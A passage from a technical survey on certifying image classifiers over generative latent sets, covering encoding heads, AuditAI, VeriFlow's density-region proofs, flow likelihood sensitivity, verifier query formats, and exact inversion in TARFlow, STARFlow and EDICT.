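The remedy is a local search that starts from z* and moves the code in small steps until the decoded picture gets the wrong label. This raised the share of valid counterexamples to 100 percent on CelebA, 92 percent on traffic signs and 96 percent on Fashion-MNIST. The CelebA searches needed a median of 2.75 steps, compared with 174 for a search that didn't start from z*. So when the verifier fails, there is usually a real mistake nearby, although the CelebA figures may rest on few cases, since at most 12 of the 100 head-turn queries at 64 × 64 pixels were unsafe for any one head. The check also doesn't establish whether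 the mislabeled picture itself has a code in Z. If it doesn't, the picture shows a weakness of the classifier but doesn't violate the property the verifier tried to prove.

### A network that helps to define its own test

The early layers F belong to the classifier under test, and they also determine which images have codes in Z. Hanspal and Lomuscio raise this objection themselves and reply that one can regard F and the encoding head together as an independent encoder, and the inverse head as a less compute-intensive replacement for the decoder followed by F. Seen this way, the method has the same structure as verification through a decoder.

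The reply is still valid when F ignores something, a case in which a decoder-based proof can be misleading. If a face has the same code with and without eyeglasses, it also has the same features, so the classifier gives both versions the same label.

The reply is less convincing when F reacts too strongly to something. Suppose a person's head turns from position 0 to position 1, and F returns the position as its only feature, but a fault adds 5 between positions 0.4 and 0.6. The task head returns "smiling" for any feature below 2, and e leaves the feature unchanged. The codes of the two end photographs are 0 and 1, every code between them gets the label "smiling", and the certificate is valid. But the half-turned head has the code 5.5 and gets the other label. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because 5.5 is outside the certified set. The proof uses the inverse head in place of F,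 so it can't expose F's mistakes. A good independent decoder would have generated a picture of the half-turned head, and the verifier would have found the fault by passing that picture through F.

This is a reason to accept the drawbacks of a decoder for some systems. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) still uses a VAE and builds its latent sets from images with altered brightness or motion blur.

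One can also define the test without using the classifier or the generator. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) starts from a sentence such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." A language model extracts the object and the change, a separate detection model finds the beak in the photograph, and the verifier receives a set of images in which only those pixels vary. But the detector found the right region in at most 55 percent of cases with any single setting, so an independent specification can easily be wrong. The user can at least inspect the marked region before the proof starts. The approach also suits a hidden beak much better than a turning head, which changes pixels all over the picture.

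### Measuring what the latent set misses

Hanspal and Lomuscio say plainly that they do not solve the problem of intended variations with codes outside Z. They measure it instead.

For segments, they generate pictures with intermediate amounts of a change, encode them, and compute each code's distance from the path between the two ends. They divide this distance by the square root of the number of latent dimensions so that codes of different lengths are comparable. The distances were clearly smaller than in an untrained latent space. They fell further when training also encouraged the encoder and decoder to invert each other, and when a discriminator guided the path.

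However, a picture is on a true segment only if the distance is exactly zero. With 256 latent numbers, even a reported value of 0.3 means an actual distance of 0.3 × √256 = 4.8. The better latent spaces also made no notable difference to the verification outcomes, so a high success rate doesn't show whether the set contains the right pictures. Hanspal and Lomuscio report these distances for traffic signs, clothing and computer-generated objects, where the intermediate pictures can be produced, but not for the turning heads on CelebA.

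For axis sets, the test is whether an attribute affects only its own latent number. It divides the largest response among the other trained numbers by the response of the attribute's own number. This ratio was near 1 with ordinary training and low when training tied each number to an attribute. Many pictures kept their label across almost the whole range of a tied number, while other latent numbers allowed only much smaller changes. This became harder to achieve with longer codes, because training had to balance good reconstructions against clearly separated attributes.

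Cutting the classifier early leaves more of it inside the proof but gives long codes that are harder to organize. If the cut is late, the features may have lost too much information for any decoder to learn from. The original network may then need retraining along with the encoding head, in which case the certificate applies to the retrained network.

### AuditAI: a shared code without an inverse

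The encoding head needs an inverse because its codes are on a side branch, while the classifier's own path runs through the features. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for an inverse by putting the codes on the classifier's path. In its system, AuditAI, the classifier is h(E(x)), where E is an encoder shared with a generative model and h is a network of five fully connected layers. E comes from BigBiGAN, a GAN trained with an encoder, for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and from a GAN inversion method for the other datasets.

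For a photograph x with the correct label y, AuditAI's certificate guarantees that h(z) = y for every code z that differs from E(x) by at most ε in the chosen latent numbers. The verifier computes bounds only for h. Like LASSI's, the certificate covers the photograph and every other real image with a code in the set. Because AuditAI lacks LASSI's exact inverse, the certificate doesn't cover the images the generator produces from those codes. Those images only illustrate what being near x in the encoder's terms might mean.

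Bharadhwaj and colleagues train h so that the proofs are likely to succeed. The next table shows the verified error, the share of test images for which the verifier could not prove the correct label on the whole set. All its tasks have two classes.

| Task and variation | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 2% | 12% | 24% | 43% |
| Faces, eyeglasses, varying pose | 1% | 20% | 37% | 48% |
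| Faces, eyeglasses, varying expression | 1% | 13% | 29% | 58% |
| Towers, vegetation, varying clouds | 2% | 14% | 32% | 44% |
| Towers, vegetation, varying brightness | 1% | 18% | 35% | 49% |

On 100 ImageNet classes, the average verified error was 20 percent at ε = 0.005, ranging from 7 percent for the easiest class to 41 percent for the hardest. At ε = 0.02, the average was 89 percent.

According to the paper's introduction, AuditAI tolerates pixel changes 25 percent larger than training against pixel noise does, at a "verified accuracy of 88%". The experiments section instead gives 20 percent and a verified error of 0.88, which would be a verified accuracy of 12 percent. The ImageNet results fit the figures in the experiments section.

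The largest sensible ε depends on the generator. Paid workers who saw pairs of real and generated chest X-rays could tell which was which only about half the time up to ε = 1.0, so those generated images looked real to them. At 4.0 and above they were right more than 70 percent of the time. As far as the paper reports, the workers were not radiologists, but an existing pneumonia detector's accuracy on the generated images also fell, from 85 percent at ε = 0.5 to 75 percent at 2.0.

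Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tested certified tower photographs by altering their brightness directly in the pixels. Of 1,000 images with a certificate at ε = 0.5, they counted 96 as open to attack in pixel space, and at ε = 1.5 they counted 85. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that up to one certified image in ten could change its label under the kind of variation named in the certificate. This is presumably because brightening a photograph moves its code out of the certified set or changes other latent numbers as well. The true share may be lower, since the bounding method they used to count vulnerable images can fail to clear a safe one.

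AuditAI also offers a quick check for new photographs. The developer combines the verified ranges of all training images into one range per tested latent number, using their averages and spreads. A user then encodes the new photograph and checks whether its number falls within that range. The check is useful as a warning, but it doesn't certify the photograph, because the photograph's other latent numbers may be unlike those of any image the verifier has examined. To certify it, the user would have to run the verifier on the photograph's own latent code.

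## VeriFlow: certifying the likely part of the data

LASSI, the encoding head and AuditAI all need a separate proof for each photograph. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) proposes one proof for the whole region where most of the data lies. The user chooses a share q, such as 90 percent, and a flow trained on the data supplies a region that holds this share of the probability. To see whether the proof covers a given photograph, one computes the photograph's code and checks a single number.

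Current verification tools cannot yet fully carry out this idea. In the paper's robustness experiment, the verifier could not handle the intended region, and the proof covers only a small box containing less than 1 percent of that region.

### A region of likely images

A flow assigns a density to every image. An upper density level set contains all images whose density exceeds some threshold. Choosing the threshold so that the set has a given probability q yields the smallest region, by volume, with that probability.

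That matters because almost all of image space is noise. In their 2024 preprint of *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner tried to prove that a classifier of 10 × 10 digits is always confident when it labels an image as a particular digit. The classifier failed, and without a flow the solver's counterexamples were noise. When they limited the search to the most likely 1 percent of the flow's images, the counterexamples looked like a 7 and an 8, which a developer can learn something from.

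A level set has a complicated shape in pixel space, and no verifier accepts such a shape as input. VeriFlow is designed so that the corresponding set of codes has a simple shape.

This begins with the base distribution, which is radial, meaning that the density of a code depends only on its norm (its distance from the origin, by some measure). VeriFlow mainly uses the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values. With two latent numbers and a standard Laplace base, the density is

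¼ · e^−(|z1| + |z2|).

The most likely codes are therefore those with the smallest norm, and a level set contains every code whose norm is at most some radius r. It holds a share 1 − (1 + r)·e^−r of the probability, which reaches 90 percent at r = 3.89. At that radius, the set is a diamond with its corners on the axes, defined by the four linear inequalities ±z1 ± z2 ≤ 3.89.

With d latent numbers, the diamond has 2 to the power d faces, but the verifier can describe it with 2d + 1 constraints instead of listing them. It introduces a helper number u for each latent number z, requires that −u ≤ z ≤ u, and requires that the helpers add up to at most r. A normal base distribution, as in Glow, would give a round ball, which requires squares to describe.

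The flow must also preserve the ranking by density. By the change-of-variables formula, the density of an image is the density of its code times the encoder's Jacobian determinant. If this determinant is the same everywhere, one image is more likely than another exactly when its code has the smaller norm. The decoder then maps the diamond exactly onto the set of images above some density threshold, and this set has the same total probability as the diamond. Abu Zaid and colleagues call such flows uniformly scaling.

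Finally, the flow must be piecewise affine, which means that its input space can be divided into regions and the flow is an affine map on each region. Additive coupling layers meet this requirement if their inner networks use rectifiers. The verifier can then treat the flow as extra layers in front of the classifier. Marabou, the solver used in these experiments, translates such networks into linear constraints, with two cases for each rectifier.

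Glow's affine coupling layers meet neither condition, because they are not piecewise affine and their determinant varies with the input. The two-pixel affine layer from the section on Glow is an example of how a varying determinant can change the ranking. It maps the image (1.0, 0.6) to the code (1.0, 0.589), which has norm 1.589, and enlarges areas there by a factor of 1.649. With a Laplace base, the code has density 0.051, so the image has density 0.051 × 1.649 = 0.084. Where the first pixel is 0, the layer changes nothing, so the image (0, 1.3) has the code (0, 1.3) and a density of 0.068. This second image is less likely than the first even though its code has a smaller norm.

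A decoded diamond still has probability q under such a flow, because the flow preserves probability when it maps codes to images, but the diamond isn't the most likely region of that size. The constant determinant therefore ensures that the region contains the most likely images, while coverage of a photograph depends only on the exact inverse.

### Checking one photograph

In the invertible two-pixel example, the photograph (1.0, 0.6) has the code (1.0, 0.2). The code's norm is 1.2, well below 3.89, so the photograph lies in the 90 percent region. Codes with norm up to 1.2 hold about 34 percent of the probability, so the photograph also lies in every region with q above about 0.34. The image (4.0, 1.6) has the code (4.0, 0), whose norm is 4.0, so it falls just outside the 90 percent region.

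The check takes one pass through the encoder and always gives an answer. Rounding errors matter only for images whose norm is very close to the radius. With the one-number decoder from the beginning, the photograph lies in no region, however large q is.

Coverage is useful only if the property holds on the whole region, and here the label changes within the region. The earlier reconstruction (1.069, 0.428) has a code of almost exactly (1.069, 0), so it is also in the region, but the classifier gives it a different label from the photograph. The classifier's score ranges from −3.89 to 3.89 across the diamond. A region that holds most of the data will usually contain examples of every class, so Abu Zaid and colleagues train a separate flow for each digit.

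### The layers and what they cost

VeriFlow consists of blocks of the form A⁻¹ ∘ C ∘ A. The affine map A mixes the channels at each position, C is an additive coupling layer, and A⁻¹ undoes the mixing. Training A determines what goes into each half of the coupling layer. The determinants of A and A⁻¹ cancel, and C preserves volume, so each block preserves volume. A final affine map sets the overall scale.

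VeriFlow keeps A invertible by storing its matrix as the product of two triangular matrices with no zeros on their diagonals. The preprint used one such matrix for the entire image, so a single layer for a 784-pixel image had over 600,000 parameters. Abu Zaid and colleagues also found that the determinants exploded on many tasks unless training kept the parameters under control. The newer design applies the same small matrix at every position, much like Glow's 1×1 convolution.

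VeriFlow modeled images better than MACow, which Abu Zaid and colleagues regard as the strongest earlier flow with a constant determinant. On CIFAR-10, VeriFlow's average negative log-likelihood was −4,500, compared with −4,216 for MACow (lower is better). If these are totals in natural-log units for pixel values from 0 to 1, VeriFlow needs about 5.9 bits per pixel value, far more than Glow's 3.35. The additive layers are probably not the main reason for this gap, since the additive flow of Behrmann and colleagues needed only 3.55. VeriFlow used only ten coupling blocks for this dataset and was trained on a laptop.

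### Does the region hold the share it promises?

The share q is a probability under the flow, and the real data may be distributed differently. Abu Zaid and colleagues therefore encode real images and test separately whether the norms and the directions of the codes match the base distribution.

VeriFlow tests the norms with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, across all radii, between the share of real codes within a radius and the share the base distribution predicts. For handwritten zeros from MNIST, the statistic was 0.0375, so a region meant to hold 90 percent of the zeros holds between about 86 and 94 percent of those tested. A difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.152). The other digits gave similar results, though not all passed the test.

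The latent codes failed the tests of direction. In a radial distribution, each latent number is positive as often as it is negative, but only about half of the 784 latent numbers passed a test of this. The codes also failed a second test, which checked whether they spread evenly over the possible directions, with a p-value too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

As an example of this combination, suppose both latent numbers in the two-pixel example were always positive for real images. The norms could still match the Laplace distribution perfectly, but real codes would fill only one quarter of the diamond, and the other three quarters would decode to images that never occur. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that their regions cover the likely digits very well but probably also contain unrealistic images. The norm test doesn't fully support the first claim, because it shows that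 the region holds about the right share of real digits, but not that these are the most likely ones.

Like the stray images in Wong and Kolter's learned sets, these images can prevent certification but cannot make a certificate false. They also make a failed proof harder to interpret.

If the norms deviate moderately (p between 0.0001 and 0.05), Abu Zaid and colleagues recalibrate by replacing the predicted radius with one within which a share q of the codes of held-out real images fall. In the two-pixel example, if the codes of 90 percent of held-out images had norms below 4.5, the radius for q = 0.9 would become 4.5. A successful proof then covers at least a share q of the held-out images, along with infinitely many other images.

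Recalibration also gives the chance that a new photograph will fall within the radius. If the radius is set at the 900th smallest norm of 999 held-out images, that chance is 90 percent for a new photograph from the same source, whatever the distribution of the norms. This is a standard result about rankings, and it does not apply to photographs from a different source. The forecast is unnecessary for a photograph already in hand, because its norm shows whether it falls within the radius.

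### One proof in place of many

The robustness experiment tests whether one proof about a region can replace many proofs about single images. The property to prove is

f(G(z)) = f(x′) for every code z in the region and every image x′ within ε of G(z).

If it holds, the classifier is robust at every image in the region, which includes a share q of the data if the flow is well calibrated. (One passage of the paper gives this share as 1 − q, which contradicts the paper's own definition.)

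This property requires the classifier to give every image in the decoded region the same label. The diamond is connected and the flow is continuous, so the decoded region is connected too. If the label never changes within ε of any image in the region, it cannot change along a path through the region either. With a flow trained on all ten digits, a classifier could therefore pass only by giving all ten the same label. With a flow for zeros, if the property is proved and the classifier labels one image in the region "zero", then it labels every image in the region "zero".

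Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a flow with one coupling block on the MNIST zeros and tested a two-layer classifier with 91 percent accuracy. They kept the classifier small so that the running times would mainly reflect the flow. For ε = 0.001, Marabou proved the property in 3.7 seconds. Separate robustness proofs for single images took longer than that in total after about 170 images with Marabou and about 160 with α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation. For ε = 0.1, the classifier was not robust, and finding a counterexample through the flow took about as long as checking 23 single images with Marabou or 7 with α,β-CROWN. MNIST has about 1,000 test images of each digit, so they suggest that a global proof could take less time than separate proofs for a fifth of them.

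However, these times are for a small box in the middle of the diamond, and the box contains less than 1 percent of the intended region. Abu Zaid and colleagues explain that they restricted the codes to this box because Marabou behaved erratically when they combined several networks. They drew the single images from the same box to keep the comparison fair, and they warn that the times may be optimistic for the intended specification.

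The restriction undermines the break-even figure for real test images. If the codes of real zeros follow the base distribution, the box contains the codes of fewer than ten of the roughly 1,000 test zeros. The proof took as long as 160 or 170 single proofs, so certifying those few images one at a time would have been much faster.

Fixing Marabou's erratic behavior would not be enough if the verifier still required a box, because a box is a poor substitute for the diamond. The largest cube that fits inside a diamond of radius r lets each of the d latent numbers vary by only r/d. With 784 latent numbers and the base distribution that the preprint recommends, such a cube holds only about half a percent of the probability, by a rough calculation, even when the diamond holds 90 percent.

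The preprint gives some evidence of how verification time grows with the size of the set. Abu Zaid and colleagues compared Marabou with ERAN, a verifier based on bound propagation, on the 10 × 10 digits, again using only part of the most likely 1 percent. For classifiers of up to 15 layers, both finished within seconds. When the set of codes grew, Marabou reached the 200-second limit, while ERAN needed 20 milliseconds for a set of the same size. Tools like ERAN therefore look more promising for large regions, despite their looser bounds.

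The robust margin in the successful proof is also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of an 8-bit gray level, and any two different 8-bit images differ by at least one full level in some pixel. The margin does not cover the rounding from saving a decoded image as an 8-bit file.

### The corners of the diamond

A solver searches for any code in the set that violates the property, whether or not that code is typical. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that current solvers tend to return extreme points. In a diamond, these are the corners, where all but one of the latent numbers are zero.

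When there are many latent numbers, the corners of the region are very unlike typical codes. The norm of a Laplace code with 100 latent numbers is close to 100, since each number contributes about 1. The region that holds the most likely 1 percent still has a radius of about 78, so it contains the code (78, 0, 0, …, 0), although the chance that any given latent number reaches 78 is about 1 in 10^34. The formula gives this code a high density, but the flow was not trained on anything like it, and the decoded image is likely to be unrealistic. Even a set described as the top 1 percent can therefore produce bad counterexamples.

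The preprint addresses this with a different radial distribution, in which the norm is log-normal with a median of 2.7 regardless of the number of dimensions. The most likely 1 percent then has a radius of about 0.85, which is less than a third of the median, whereas with the Laplace base the radius is more than three quarters of the median. This moves the corners closer to the ordinary codes but does not remove them.

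This distribution strictly breaks one of the rules, because its density falls very close to the origin, leaving a small hole in the middle of the exact level set. With 100 latent numbers, the density peaks at a norm of about 0.00000000004. Abu Zaid and colleagues ignore the hole, which is harmless for a certificate because the verifier then checks slightly more than it has to.

### Small changes in pixels, large changes in likelihood

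A region defined by density is only as stable as the density. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, searched for small pixel changes that make a flow assign low likelihood to an ordinary photograph. The next table gives the average result for Glow on CIFAR-10 in bits per pixel value, where higher means less likely. The first column is the largest change allowed per pixel value, apparently in gray levels.

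| Change | Ordinary training | Hybrid training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.9 |

The search also worked in the other direction. With changes of up to 8, an image of pure noise reached 4.2, not far from the photographs' values.

Pope and colleagues explain the effect with a linear flow. For an image at the average of the data, a shift lowers the density most in the direction in which the training images vary least. If the standard deviation in that direction is 0.01, a shift of 0.05 is five standard deviations and divides the density by about 270,000. Photographs have many such directions because neighboring pixels are usually similar.

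Hybrid training, which mixes attacked and clean images in equal numbers, removed most of the sensitivity but gave slightly worse results on clean images. Pope and colleagues tested this with specific attacks, so a stronger one might do more damage.

For VeriFlow with a Laplace base, likelihood and norm are the same up to a constant, so if the density is sensitive, a small change can easily move a photograph out of the certified region. If such a flow were as sensitive on CIFAR-10 as Glow was, a change of one gray level would add about 6,200 to the norm, which is normally about 3,070. The 90 percent radius would be about 3,140, so the altered photograph would look identical but fall outside the region. The certificate would still be true, and the norm check would correctly show that it doesn't cover the altered photograph. The margin ε is meant to absorb such changes, but it would have to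 be at least one gray level to do so.

Newer work shows that flows still make the opposite error of assigning a high likelihood to the wrong kind of image. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026), a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns a higher likelihood to the house numbers of SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own test images. Nalisnick and colleagues described this in 2019 and attributed it to the lower variance of the house-number pixels. The 2026 paper concludes that variance cannot be the explanation, because adding noise with a spread of 0.08 to the house numbers lowers their likelihood below that of CIFAR-10. It describes this noise as very small, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it is about 20 gray levels. Work on a remedy continues, for example in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

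If a flow with a constant determinant makes the same error, house numbers have smaller norms than the photographs it was trained on and pass the norm check more easily. Passing the check still means that the certificate covers an image, but it doesn't show that the image resembles the training data.

### Which verifiers accept such a specification

VeriFlow's robustness property involves a flow, two copies of the classifier and a diamond-shaped set of codes. Abu Zaid and colleagues checked it only with Marabou because α,β-CROWN did not support this type of specification. This is a serious restriction, since α,β-CROWN won the annual competition for neural network verifiers in 2025 and 2026, and Marabou did not take part in either year.

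Part of the problem was VNN-LIB, the common language for such queries. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 assumed a single network with one input and one output. Users who needed several networks merged them into one file, as the VeriFlow preprint did with the flow and the classifier. With a merged file, a solver can't share bounds between two copies of the same network, and the file it verifies is not the one deployed.

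*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on December 14, 2025. A query can now refer to several networks and declare two of them identical, which VeriFlow needs for its two copies of the classifier. A query can also declare all values as real numbers, which explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding. A reader of such a query at least knows that the proof may not hold for the running program.

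Support for the new language is growing, but the published results do not show which tools could run VeriFlow's full query. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every benchmark in the main track had a version in the new language. The tools handled most of these versions and fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they did not support. A tool can comply with the standard even if it declares that it accepts only single networks. Agate, a new participant, combines a network and a query in the new language into a single model, but its developer describes it as an early implementation, and it finished last of 13.

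Tools also differ in the sets of codes they can represent. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list nnenum and NNV as tools based on star sets. Star sets are defined by linear constraints, so they can represent a diamond exactly. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, shapes whose faces are all symmetric about their centers. With three latent numbers, the diamond is an octahedron, which is not a zonotope because its triangular faces lack this symmetry. Abu Zaid and colleagues write that zonotopes or even boxes can represent VeriFlow's region precisely, but this is true only if the base distribution uses the largest absolute value as its norm, which makes the region a box. They had considered this option in the preprint and expected problems with the quality of the fit.

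A tool that accepts only boxes and a single network could still handle the query if it were encoded as one merged network. This encoding is a simple derivation, not a published method. The merged network takes a code z and a pixel change δ and computes the labels of G(z) and G(z) + δ. Since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), a few rectifiers can also output the norm of z. The verifier then searches a box of codes for a case where the norm is at most r and the labels differ. Finding none proves the property on the whole diamond. The difficulty is that, for d latent numbers, the starting box has d! times the volume of the diamond. This factor is 2 for two latent numbers and 3.6 million for ten, and a verifier for MNIST would have to handle 784 latent numbers.

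## TARFlow, STARFlow and reversible diffusion: stronger generators with an inverse

Generators have improved greatly since Glow, and some newer ones also have an exact inverse. For a certificate, the inverse must hold along the whole path from pixels to code and back, including any step a system adds before or after the invertible part.

### TARFlow: one patch after another

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, introduced TARFlow, a flow built from transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer processes a sequence, and its attention layers compute a weighted average over the elements of the sequence, with weights that depend on the elements themselves. TARFlow cuts a 64 × 64 image into a sequence of 1,024 patches of 2 × 2 pixels. A block leaves the first patch unchanged and turns every later patch x_i into

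y_i = (x_i − μ_i) · exp(−α_i).

The transformer computes the shift μ_i and the log-scale α_i only from the patches before x_i. The inverse is x_i = y_i · exp(α_i) + μ_i, so inverting the block doesn't require inverting the transformer, just as inverting a coupling layer doesn't require inverting its inner network. With only two patches, the block is an affine coupling layer.

Suppose an image has three one-pixel patches, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, and the block subtracts from each patch the average of the earlier ones. The code is (1.0, −0.4, −0.3). All the averages come from the known image, so the block can encode every patch at the same time. Decoding has to go in order, because it must recover the second patch, −0.4 + 1.0 = 0.6, before it can compute the average of 1.0 and 0.6 that it needs for the third.

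The full model has eight such blocks with eight attention layers each, and reverses the order of the patches between blocks. Encoding takes one parallel pass per block, while decoding takes about a thousand steps per block. Decoding 32 images of 64 × 64 pixels took about two minutes on one graphics card.

On ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64 pixels, TARFlow needs 2.99 bits per pixel value, compared with 3.81 for Glow and 3.20 for the best earlier model that Zhai and colleagues list. They measure image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of features that a trained network extracts from generated and real images (lower is better). TARFlow reached an FID of 2.66 at 64 × 64 and 5.03 at 128 × 128, where the GAN BigGAN-deep had 5.70. Ruscio and colleagues could not reproduce the FID of 2.90 that Zhai's team reported for a smaller version at 64 × 64, so the exact quality figures are somewhat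 uncertain.

The likelihood and the image quality come from differently trained models, which matters for coverage. The model with 2.99 bits was trained with only the usual small noise that fills the gaps between gray levels. When Zhai's team tried to generate images after such training, they had constant numerical problems and got no sensible pictures. They suspect that the flow becomes ill-conditioned, which would be the exploding inverse that Behrmann and colleagues found in Glow. The models with good FID were trained with much stronger Gaussian noise. On a scale from −1 to 1, its standard deviation was 0.05 at 64 × 64 pixels and 0.15 at 128 × 128, or about 6 and 19 gray levels.

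### The step after the inverse

Because its training images are noisy, TARFlow ends with a denoising step,

x = y + σ² · (gradient of log p at y),

where y is the flow's output, σ is the spread of the training noise and p is the flow's own density. The step moves the picture towards more likely pictures. It is not part of the flow's inverse, so including it in G brings back reconstruction error.

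If the training images are normally distributed along some direction in image space, with standard deviation s, the denoising step multiplies an image's deviation from the average in that direction by s²/(s² + σ²). With σ = 0.05, this factor is 0.99 when s = 0.5 and 0.04 when s = 0.01. In the second case, the step removes nearly all of a photograph's fine texture in that direction, even if the photograph contained no noise.

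Leaving out the denoising step makes the round trip exact again. The photograph is then in the decoded set, but typical codes decode to noisy pictures. The photograph's code is also unusual. In the direction with s = 0.01, the codes of clean photographs have a spread of about 0.2 instead of 1, because the flow was trained on noisy photographs. A region like VeriFlow's, whose radius comes from the base distribution, would therefore contain the wrong share of clean photographs until it was recalibrated.

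Another option is to move the denoising step into the classifier, which then denoises every input before labeling it. This is a simple rearrangement, not a published method. The flow's inverse is exact and the photograph is covered. However, the certificate applies to the new classifier rather than the original, and the verifier has to handle the gradient of the flow's density.

Training without noise is a poor solution. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Ruscio and colleagues got an FID of 6.55 from an improved TARFlow with noise and denoising, and 40.83 from the same design trained on clean images. One version of their own method, NFM-D, does better. It tells the flow how noisy the target images are and trains it at all noise levels, including levels close to zero. To generate a picture, the user sets the level to zero and gets a clean image directly from the flow. At 64 × 64 pixels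 on ImageNet, NFM-D had an FID of 4.59, slightly better than the 4.89 of the improved TARFlow with denoising, at nearly the same size. So an exact inverse on clean pixels no longer has to cost image quality, at least at this size. (The version that lost its inverse to rounding was NFM-R, which trains on a different objective.)

Guidance also changes the generator. To get more recognizable pictures, TARFlow computes μ and α with and without the class label and exaggerates the difference. In one test by Zhai's team, this lowered the FID from 25.3 to 5.7. The exaggerated values still depend only on earlier patches, so the guided generator also has an exact inverse, but it differs from the unguided generator's inverse. A system that encodes a photograph without guidance and decodes with it therefore does not get the photograph back.

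*Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives up the exact inverse and trains a second network to approximate the slow decoding direction. This makes generation up to a hundred times faster and improves the pictures, but the photograph is only close to the decoded set, as with a VAE. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (2026) keeps TARFlow's type of block and its exact inverse.

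### STARFlow: an exact flow behind a lossy autoencoder

*STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of flow to the codes of a separately trained autoencoder. The autoencoder reduces the 196,608 values of a 256 × 256 color image to 4,096, which the flow then turns into 4,096 latent numbers. Training again requires noise, here added to the codes with a spread of 0.3. Gu's team retrained the decoder to produce clean images from noisy codes instead of adding a denoising step.

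The change improved the pictures considerably. At 256 × 256 pixels, the FID was 5.56 for a TARFlow on pixels, 4.69 for STARFlow's architecture on pixels, and 2.40 for STARFlow itself. At 512 × 512, STARFlow's FID was 3.00.

The flow's inverse returns the autoencoder's code exactly, but the code is too short for the decoder to reproduce most photographs exactly. Gu and colleagues write that encoding and decoding an image for editing "introduce no information loss". This is true of the flow but not of the autoencoder, for which their own formula uses an "approximately equal" sign.

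They also tested the decoder separately by encoding 50,000 real images, adding the noise and decoding them. The reconstructions had an FID of 2.73, worse than the generated images' 2.40, and they conclude that the decoder may now limit the whole system. But FID compares collections of images, so neither figure measures the distance between a photograph and its reconstruction. The diffusion experiments below measure that distance for a similar autoencoder.

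### How diffusion inversion drifts

A diffusion model is a network trained to predict the noise in a noisy image. To generate a picture, a sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. In DDIM, a common sampler without randomness, the step is

x_{t−1} = a·x_t + b·ε(x_t),

where ε is the predicted noise and a and b are known constants for each step. To run this step backwards, one would need ε(x_t), but x_t is the unknown. DDIM inversion uses ε(x_{t−1}) instead, on the assumption that the prediction changes little between steps.

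For an image of one number, with a = 1.1, b = −0.2 and ε(x) = x², the noisy value 1.0 becomes 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. Inverting 0.9 using ε(0.9) as the substitute gives (0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81)/1.1 = 0.965, and generating from 0.965 gives 0.876 instead of 0.9. This error comes from a single step, and a real sampler takes dozens.

Wallace, Gokul and Naik (2022), in *EDICT*, removed the approximation by borrowing the idea of the coupling layer. Their sampler keeps two copies of the image, x and y, and uses each to update the other:

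x_{t−1} = a·x_t + b·ε(y_t)

y_{t−1} = a·y_t + b·ε(x_{t−1})

The inverse step first recovers y_t using ε(x_{t−1}), which can be computed from the known x_{t−1}, and then uses y_t to recover x_t. In the example, x and y both start at 1.0 and become 0.9 and 0.938. Inverting the step gives y = (0.938 + 0.2 × 0.81)/1.1 = 1.0 and then x = (0.9 + 0.2 × 1.0)/1.1 = 1.0. The method works with an existing diffusion model without retraining, but takes about twice as long as DDIM.

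The two copies can drift apart and spoil the picture, so Wallace and colleagues blend them after each step. Each copy in turn becomes 93 percent itself and 7 percent the other, which multiplies the difference between them by 0.93² = 0.865. Undoing the blending during inversion multiplies any difference, including rounding error, by about 1,400 over 50 steps. With 50 percent blending, the factor would be about 10 to the power 30. They therefore run the sampler in 64-bit arithmetic.

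EDICT achieves the image round trip but not the code round trip. A photograph gets a pair of codes, one per copy, and this pair decodes to the photograph exactly. But a neighboring pair usually decodes to two slightly different images. A system that receives only the first image has to start both copies from it, and so ends up with a different pair of codes. In the example (without blending), the first image decoded from the pair (1.0, 1.0) is 0.9, but encoding 0.9 gives (0.988, 0.965). EDICT could therefore support a certificate for a classifier that operates on pixels, but not LASSI's proof, which needs the code round trip.

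### The error that remains

Wallace's team tested EDICT with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that works on autoencoder codes. They encoded and decoded 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes. The next table shows their mean squared errors converted to gray levels out of 255.

| Steps | Autoencoder alone | EDICT | DDIM without text | DDIM with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 22.1 | 82.4 |
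| 200 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 19.5 | 89.9 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 17.6 | 91.0 |

EDICT's error equals the autoencoder's to all six published decimal places, so the diffusion part adds no measurable error. DDIM does badly with a text description because guidance makes the predicted noise change sharply from step to step. Even if the diffusion part is inverted perfectly, the closest image the pipeline returns is 16 gray levels away from the photograph, and a better sampler cannot reduce this distance. Adding back the residual would put the photograph in the set, but with the same drawback as for a VAE.

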